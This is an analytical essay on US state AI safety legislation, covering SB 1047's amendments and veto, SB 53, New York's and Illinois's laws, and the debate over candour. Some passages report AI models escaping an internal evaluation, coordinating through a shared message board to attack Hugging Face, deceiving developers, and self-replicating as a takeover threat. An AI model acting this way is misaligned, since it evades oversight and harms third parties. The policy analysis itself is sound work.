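| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a new nine-member board |
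| Certification | Filed with the Division under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Starting to train | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No such ban; it applied only to use and release |
| Fines before any harm | Yes | Only if the danger was imminent |
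| Court orders before any harm | Only if the danger was imminent | Allowed, under the state's general rules on injunctions |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |

Lawmakers first removed the exemption for models that developers had determined to be safe. The original bill let a developer make this "positive safety determination" before training, for example because the new model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than one already known to be safe. Lawmakers renamed this the limited duty exemption before removing it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, a developer who claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith could stay within the law by reporting the mistake and taking the model out of operation.

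The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed this among the changes that would clarify and strengthen the bill. The change added protection, because a developer that wrongly exempted itself would have trained its model without a protocol or a means of shutdown. However, it also required developers of large but harmless models to do all the paperwork.

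Business groups asked for most of the other changes. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to the perjury clause, to courts' power to order a model's deletion, and to the "ambiguous and ambitious" remit of the new Division. But the most detailed list of demands came from Anthropic, which shared the sponsors' fears. On 23 July, it wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if lawmakers made all the changes in its letter (Anthropic, 2024).

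Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its executives had spent months on the company's own responsible scaling policy, and applying it to a product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. It warned that a new agency that had never built a frontier model might force the whole industry to adopt the wrong practices. Anthropic wanted the state to check only that companies published a safety protocol, followed it and told the truth about it. If a catastrophe then happened and a poor protocol had contributed, the company would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought AI developers should be treated differently from laptop makers, whom courts would not blame for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because developers can train a model to refuse.

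Wiener accepted roughly half of this. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the removal of the Division, the perjury clause and fines in cases without harm or imminent risk. Anthropic had asked for all three changes. It had also complained about "reasonable assurance" and proposed that courts consider a company's protocol when judging "reasonable care", which the final bill required. Lawmakers refused to drop the identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, or to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. They also kept the clause on other grave harms, which Anthropic considered too vague.

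### What the amendments cost

Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought that the technology lobby had greatly weakened the bill. In *California SB 1047*, they wrote that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm, which they compared to holding an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill. The final text does not quite support them. It required harm or imminent danger for fines but not for injunctions, whereas the February version had required it for injunctions but not for fines. A month before the veto, Anthropic was still complaining that the attorney general could enforce the entire bill by injunction before anything went wrong. Calvin pointed out, however, that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. A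 prosecutor might have struggled to show that a missing test record did so.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, was less gloomy. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he regarded many of the changes over its life as strict improvements, and thought the compromises with Anthropic weakened the bill's protections "somewhat". Some amendments clearly helped. They would have let the public read the protocols and audit reports, which in the earlier version went only to the Division, and would have subjected auditors to binding rules and fines for lying.

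The change from requiring reasonable assurance to requiring reasonable care may have weakened the bill more than the loss of the Division. A developer would struggle to give reasonable assurance that a model is safe if nobody knows how to tell, but it could claim reasonable care by arguing that it did what a sensible company would have done and that the rest of the industry was just as ignorant. The difference might have been small for bioweapons, where companies had tests and filters. But the industry had no reliable way to tell whether a model that might deceive its testers was safe, and the new wording shifted more of the risk from that ignorance to the public. The amended bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, which limited the damage, but it no longer banned training one.

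Liability also deters poorly when the harm is large enough. A company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, whether its model does $5 billion of damage or $500 billion, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Anthropic itself wrote in July that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and its proposal would have improved those incentives for disasters a company could survive.

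### Why supporters still wanted it

In a statement Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Geoffrey Hinton called the bill a very sensible approach and said he wanted "legislation with real teeth". Yoshua Bengio, who had called it a bare minimum, published an article supporting it on the day of the Assembly vote. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, also backed it.

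Few supporters claimed that the bill would do much. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, read the full text before signing a letter of support because he did not want to defer to the people around him. *My takes on SB-1047* (leogao, 2024) describes how he checked the meaning of "reasonable care" and "materially contribute" with a law professor. One of the bill's sponsors had recommended the professor, who had no direct part in drafting or lobbying for it. Gao would have preferred a completely independent lawyer but could not afford one in the time available. He concluded that the bill was "quite mild".

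Scott Aaronson thought that SB 1047 did "remarkably little" for a bill that caused such a fight. He argued that anyone serious about a problem has to accept an available positive step rather than hold out for a utopian one that isn't available. OpenAI argued that Congress, not California, should regulate AI. Aaronson replied that everyone agreed, but that Congress had essentially no chance of acting soon, and that a California law would reach nearly every important developer anyway. He also asked why people who found the danger ridiculous should object to paying for a catastrophe they believed AI would never cause.

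That argument works for liability but not for the bill's other requirements. A company would have had to write protocols, hire auditors and file statements even if no catastrophe occurred. Anthropic, which knew what such work cost, considered it manageable for any company that could spend $100 million on a model.

Aaronson also said that to someone who expects AI to improve itself to superhuman levels within a short time, the bill would be "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought it would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step. Gary Marcus complained that the bill's standard of care was weak and hard to enforce, but he still wanted Newsom to sign it.

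Alexander also supported the bill for its political effects. It showed that people worried about extinction would oppose some of the richest companies in the industry, and he was surprised that socialist magazines covered the fight so fairly. Their writers had long suspected safety advocates of advertising the technology by exaggerating its power. Alexander thought socialists and safety advocates might now treat each other as allies of convenience.

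### Objections from people who took the danger seriously

The value of a safety protocol depends on the company that writes it. A contribution to *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* describes how a developer might report that its model can do original AI research in words that hide what this implies. The contributor argued that governments would need people able to read such documents critically, and that one bill in 2024 could not solve every problem. The amendments had made such scrutiny harder by abolishing the body that would have reviewed companies' certifications every year, and an attorney general's office has no particular reason to employ people who can spot misleading statements about AI research.

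A commenter named Neil argued under Aaronson's post that courts would compare each company's protocol with those of its competitors, so the safest legal defence would be to do what everyone else did. If companies copied one another and the shared method had a flaw, they would all fail in the same way and probably all escape liability. The bill did direct courts to make that comparison. But courts already consider what a reasonable company would do in ordinary negligence cases, so companies faced some pressure to conform without the bill. The bill would also have let a court give a company credit for a protocol that was better than its rivals'. Whether this would have kept companies experimenting depends on how much they fear standing out, which nobody could test in advance.

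Open-weight models caused the longest argument. Safety researchers at universities rely on them because they can study the models' internals without a company's permission. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) records opponents' warnings that the bill would devastate open development and even impede safety work. The amendments partly addressed these concerns. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, small fine-tuners had no duties, and a developer was responsible only for harm that its model had materially enabled.

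They did not satisfy Nick Moran, another of Aaronson's commenters. Moran agreed that companies should test their models, but objected that developers who published weights had to guard against everything others might do with them. The bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning only up to a certain cost, but set no such limit for other modifications or for combining the model with other software. An attacker might use a harmless coding model to suggest small edits and a separate search program to assemble them into a weapon. Moran couldn't see how anyone could test for that, and concluded that the bill effectively outlawed publishing the weights of the largest models.

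Aaronson answered with a hypothetical case. A developer finds that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day of computing, and a third uses the modified model to kill ten million people. Aaronson considered only the third a murderer, but he thought the first two had been reckless. He thought the bill would be working as intended if it stopped the developer from publishing the weights.

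This works well for a model that is dangerous as soon as someone removes its safeguards, but poorly for Moran's coding model, which is harmless until someone builds something else around it. The bill excluded harm from combined software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it, but a developer would have had to guess how a court would read "materially". One untidily drafted clause can also be read as making the developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, whereas both sides assumed that the developer was responsible for copies that cost less to fine-tune.

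The remaining worry was that the law's scope would expand. A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047* recalled warnings from the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy analyst Dean Ball that regulators, once they exist, look for things to regulate. The commenter imagined Newsom seeing a false image on social media and calling the attorney general to demand that the state shut down Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. In this scenario the attorney general replies that the law deals only with catastrophes, but the commenter did not see what in the amended bill would stop the state from using it for other purposes anyway.

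A court would have had to agree to any injunction, the agency's safety guidance did not bind developers, and the $100 million threshold kept most of the industry out of reach. None of these barriers would have stopped a future legislature from rewriting the law. Aaronson considered a similar fear the only reasonable explanation for the strength of the opposition, and replied that the same argument would rule out any AI regulation. That does not show the objection is wrong. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) also urged the state to resist using the bill for unrelated goals.

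### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

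Alexander doubted that anyone in the world shared the governor's objection that the bill covered only the largest models. Opponents had complained that it might burden small developers, and supporters had promised that it would not. But the objection looked stronger within months, when DeepSeek's cheap model appeared. The February draft had addressed it by also covering any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, but lawmakers removed that clause.

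Even so, this was a strange reason for a veto. A law covering the largest models would have protected people from some dangerous systems, and the veto left all of them uncovered. If Newsom feared that a narrow law would make the public complacent, he was making the substitution argument, and he offered no evidence for it. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but a law covering small models would have threatened innovation more.

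Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying the same standards whether a system made critical decisions or performed "the most basic functions". Regulating by use is sensible for software that screens job applicants, where the employer's use creates the risk, but it does little about a general-purpose model that terrorists can adapt. Alexander asked whether the state should regulate al-Qaeda instead of the company that trained the model, and whether al-Qaeda would comply. A rule about uses also wouldn't cover a misaligned model that did damage inside the company before deployment.

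Last, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He praised the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks. The bill would have required developers to consider the Institute's guidance, test their models, keep the results and report incidents. This would have produced evidence of the kind he wanted, which gave him some reason to support the bill. He could fairly reply that it would also have set developers' duties before that evidence came in, although the state could have updated the thresholds and guidance every year.

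Alexander suspected that Newsom had other motives for the veto. Ron Conway, a technology investor, had helped organise the industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, had given $200,000 to the campaign against the recall, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway's influence is a plausible explanation, but Alexander had no direct evidence that Conway or anyone else changed the governor's mind.

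### Whether the concessions won any support

The amendments more or less persuaded Anthropic. In its August letter, the company judged the new version to be halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain of this. Alexander counts Anthropic as an eventual supporter, but the letter does not ask Newsom to sign.

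Almost no other opponent of the bill is on record as having changed sides because of the amendments. OpenAI came out against it on about the same day as Anthropic's letter. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). If he was right, no amendment to the text could have satisfied OpenAI. Google and Meta remained opposed. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's structure. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that the new version remained fundamentally flawed.

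Senate support for the bill also fell after the amendments. The Senate had passed the earlier, stricter version by 32 to 1 in May. It passed the weaker one by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The drop does not show that the amendments lost votes, because opposition had grown in the meantime. In May few people outside the industry had heard of the bill, and by August Nancy Pelosi and a well-funded campaign by investors were fighting it. Without the changes, the second vote might have been closer, or the Appropriations Committee might have stopped the bill before the Assembly could vote on it. If so, the concessions got the bill through the legislature, but they did not persuade the governor to sign it. In his veto message, he did not mention perjury or fines before harm, the matters on which Wiener had conceded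 most.

Public opinion was probably never the obstacle to SB 1047. After opponents published a poll with loaded wording, people from both sides worked out a fairer question together. Californians who were asked that question supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

Kohler and Klaus thought the bill attracted so much criticism partly because its first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that it did not need. Anthropic likewise blamed the bill's supporters for underrating the harm done by unnecessary burdens until very late. Critics kept attacking the early draft after Wiener had changed it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists perjury and the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed. On this reading, Wiener should have left the dispensable provisions out of the February draft, which might have prevented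 some of the opposition. By August most opponents had taken a public position and had little reason to reverse it.

It also mattered that only Anthropic had said what changes would win its support. Wiener gave up the Division, the stricter standard and most fines without a promise from OpenAI, Google, Meta or the governor to support the amended bill. These were closer to one-sided concessions than a bargain, although they may still have been the best way to get the bill to Newsom's desk.

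Some disappointed supporters warned that the industry had turned down the lightest law it would ever be offered. The podcaster Rob Wiblin asked whether safety advocates should now join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one much larger bill. Ball, who regarded most safety advocates as friends of technology, hoped they would not. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements, and bet that if the community put real effort into any one of these, "something sensible would emerge".

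## 2025: transparency laws, and the case against asking for little

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar. Their draft report of 18 March 2025 divided safety advocates. Some groups backed its proposals, which included third-party audits of a model's risk, while critics wanted tougher rules to hold companies accountable, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025).

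The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and someone independent would check. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but the group did not seriously discuss legal liability.

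Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and announced the new version on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Later amendments removed much of the bill's provision for verification. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and stopped the attorney general from adjusting by regulation which developers the law covers. Transformer reported that OpenAI also asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

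### What SB 53 asks of a developer

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is preparing such a model.

The company must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law leaves the details to the company, but the company must follow its framework. If it doesn't, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). That maximum is 0.05% of this company's revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed far larger fines, but only after harm or when danger was imminent.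 SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines from a company that has harmed nobody.

When the company releases the model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

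The company must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. They are a theft of weights that injures or kills someone, a loss of control that does the same, and catastrophic damage, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of property damage. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer.

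Finally, SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments had narrowed the group. The final text covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who learns that the company has broken its framework can still rely on California's general protection for employees who report violations of law. But SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting a grave danger that breaks no law.

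The biggest loss from SB 1047 is its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If a company's tests show that its model gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus, SB 53 still lets the company release the model, provided the company's own framework allows the release and the company publishes an honest summary. SB 53 also has no duty of care and, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes, creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. Wiener also gave up the annual audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

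### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature went further at first. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and told developers to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to SB 53 in many respects.

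A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature once a year, a difference that may matter later.

Illinois then restored the audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had first adopted a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (MeriTalk), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The comparison of the three laws below draws mostly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

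| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

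To keep the auditor honest, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who checks compliance, not whether the framework is demanding enough.

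Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. Its veto delayed them by two years, and a different state will now require them.

### The case for the smaller laws

Advocates of SB 53 could point out that it passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But the comparison covers few bills, and the legislatures in both California and New York had approved stronger bills before a governor vetoed them or had them rewritten. Pritzker signed the audit requirement that Newsom and Hochul had avoided, so how much advocates have to give up seems to depend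 a good deal on the governor.

The laws also give developers' promises legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune (2026)). Before SB 53, this would have been a dispute about a voluntary commitment. Now a prosecutor could take it to court, but the judge would have to interpret text that the company wrote, and vague wording helps the company's defence.

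Published frameworks could also matter in lawsuits unrelated to SB 53. Transformer suggests that courts could use them to decide what counts as an industry standard or reasonable care. If so, a transparency law might restore a little of the liability that Wiener gave up, at least for companies that fall behind their competitors.

Supporters also hope that transparency will produce evidence for stronger laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as SB 53's purpose. They call the law "a critical first step" and write that it should not be the last, partly because AI may soon automate AI research. The report's contributors include two insiders: Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, and a person who now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

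### What ARI said was missing

In November 2025, ARI criticized SB 53 as a model for Congress, calling it a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. Nobody has the job of checking whether companies keep their promises, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI quoted Newsom's own working group, which wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's success in distorting public understanding. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where safety requires verified compliance.

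ARI also complained that a company which finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is slightly too strong, because a company must keep any promise in its framework to reduce such a risk. But it may leave that promise out, and enforcement gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause near certain danger levels (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Nobody has shown that SB 53 caused this, and Anthropic gave other reasons.

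ARI's remaining objections apply mainly to a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could fix SB 53 quickly, whereas Congress might leave a weak standard in place for a decade. ARI also wanted federal experts to have legal powers to respond to an emergency, and SB 53 gives California no such powers when it learns of one.

### The first year

Elon Musk's xAI shows how little it takes to declare compliance. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework, which states near the top that it complies with the act. No state official has to confirm that statement. xAI (2026) replaced the document six months later.

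The deadlines made companies publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says xAI and four larger or older rivals produced fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds and outside testing, but the thresholds don't have to be numerical or the testers independent.

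The law's most serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) covers a hearing held on 10 August in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. When legislators asked about the hack, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told them that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

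Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached much the same view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the category for deceptive models might cover the breach, but that OpenAI could dispute every part of the definition, above all the requirement that the incident demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would have had the same gap. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that officials often need a report before they can tell whether an incident meets such conditions. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. They also want fuller reports, since the current laws require little more than a date and a short description.

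The public first learned about the breach from Hugging Face, and OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate on terms it set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Even so, they found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board and some 700 had joined the attack. An auditor under a law like Illinois's would have had a right to the documents it reasonably needed, though only to check compliance.

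Other officials had to ask for information. Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. By February he had begun building an AI accountability programme, and his office was also investigating xAI, though over sexual images made without consent rather than catastrophic risk (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)).

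No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early September 2026. Companies may have been obeying the law, or nobody may have been checking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public cannot find out by requesting the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first anonymized summary of the reports on 1 January 2027.

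Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible but not certain, because the bill expressly listed a model acting on its own among reportable incidents, but it too required the incident to increase the risk of a critical harm. A former OpenAI employee claimed more modestly that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead.

The breach is also some evidence on whether a weak law helps or hinders a strong one. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson answered that Newsom had since signed SB 53. Politicians would be expected to use a weak law this way if the substitution argument is right. But in 2025 Newsom had admitted that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as ARI reported, and Illinois had passed its audit requirements before the breach became public.

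OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require stronger security throughout development, and monitoring of models during training and testing. An executive at another AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Supporters of stepping stones can count OpenAI's request as a success, but the incident that prompted it came to light without SB 53's reporting system.

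### The argument for candour

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that advocates harm their cause by asking for so little. His MIRI essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, appeared in June 2025, two weeks before Wiener expanded SB 53. It describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with "much bigger" worries, that AI might begin improving itself within three years and wipe everyone out.

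Soares had advised people who drafted SB 1047 to say much more plainly that AI could cause human extinction. One of them later told him that the veto proved him wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had talked about losing a race with China, and that J.D. Vance had said regulation would entrench the big technology companies. He concluded that politicians had seen SB 1047 as an attempt at regulatory capture in an ordinary young industry. He argued that people who believed everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports, so listeners would find the request "fishy" and look for another motive.

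The quotations are weak support for this, because Cruz and Vance were talking about AI regulation in general. Soares also understates the bill's requirements when he says that it "more-or-less" required annual safety reports, because he leaves out its duty of care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. His argument fits SB 53 better than the bill he was criticising.

His other evidence was the reception of a book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. It argues that if any company or government builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, so governments must stop all of them. MIRI sought early praise from about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.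 The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were changing his or her view of what people in Washington would accept.

People can endorse a book without committing to a vote. Soares reports that some members of Congress praised the book in private but none would in public, and that most people who worked in AI declined to comment. His friend added that a blunt message that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

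One reader commenting on the essay questioned whether a tougher SB 1047 would have won anyone over. The reader argued that it would not have swayed the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the bill and had probably persuaded Newsom, and that it would have given them more to attack. The reader thought politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved.

Soares conceded that he had no firm view on whether a franker bill would have been more likely to pass. He remembered telling the drafters that it would be less likely, though he wasn't sure he could trust his memory. He cared about the debate, because a bill built around safety reports gave everyone who read about it the impression that safety reports were roughly the right answer. An adviser who talks only about biological weapons one year may also lose an official's patience by returning the next year to say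 that everyone is going to die.

This worry differs from substitution, which can happen only if a weak law passes. If Soares is right, even a modest bill that fails can make a strong law less likely by leading politicians to think the danger is small. He may be right about some officials, but he offers only anecdotes, and the drafters could offer anecdotes too.

### Doing both

The reader who challenged Soares also thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though not by nearly enough. An advocate can hold that position without concealing the danger. They can tell a legislator that superintelligence might kill everyone, that the proposed bill would not prevent this, and that it deserves support anyway because it would help officials notice dangers early.

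Some of the best-known people in the field have backed a mild bill and still asked for a ban. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed it, having publicly supported the milder SB 1047 the year before. They had been frank about the risk of extinction throughout. The statement was easier to support than a bill would have been, since it did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

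Famous scientists risk less by being blunt than lobbyists who need to keep getting meetings, so the legislators who wrote the laws are a better test of how risky bluntness is. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the work as finished. On 3 September he joined Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, and other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down, but he did not ask for a complete pause. Both men spoke after the Hugging Face breach had made the danger easier to discuss, so their example doesn't show how much the same words would have hurt them while Newsom was deciding whether to sign.

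Safety advocates find it harder to be candid when they join coalitions. In StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*, several groups ask for SB 53, arguing that governments acted too late on social media and that millions of young people now use advanced AI. That is an odd argument for a law about incidents that kill dozens of people, but it may well have been sincere, because groups such as the Center for Digital Democracy do not exist mainly to prevent extinction. A safety advocate who signs such a letter has hidden nothing if they also describe the larger danger elsewhere, but a governor who reads only the letter will not learn of it.

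## 2024 to 2026: rules against misuse or rules against misaligned AI

In May 2024, before most of the amendments to SB 1047, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent about four hours reading the bill and writing up his view. He found it "pretty good", if lawmakers fixed a few definitions and the state enforced it sensibly. He worried most about AI systems acting on their own against their developers' wishes. He worried less about people misusing a model through a service run by its developer, because he expected small disasters to come before large ones. For example, a botched attack with a biological weapon might kill its makers and a dozen other people, and governments and companies could then respond.

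At that stage the bill treated a model as hazardous if it could help cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Greenblatt thought this threshold was somewhat too low. He wanted regulation to focus on far larger harms, such as the deaths of more than 100 million people or an AI takeover. He also worried that a low threshold would effectively ban companies from publishing the weights of models that couldn't cause harm on that scale. But he acknowledged that the difference might not matter for long, since models that can cause $500 million of damage in one incident might soon be followed by models that double a competent country's capacity for cyberattacks.

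He drafted a higher threshold, which he called premature. A model would count as hazardous if there was more than a 10% chance that it could do any of five things.

The first was to copy itself and survive without an organized effort to stop it, for example by earning over $1 billion and acquiring computers to run on. This concerns loss of control, because even a criminal who started the process on purpose could not count on being able to end it. The second was to more than double the speed of research on AI capabilities. Faster research kills nobody directly, so a law based on deaths and financial damage would not cover it. It bears mainly on misalignment, because it leaves people less time to learn how to control more powerful systems before they arrive.

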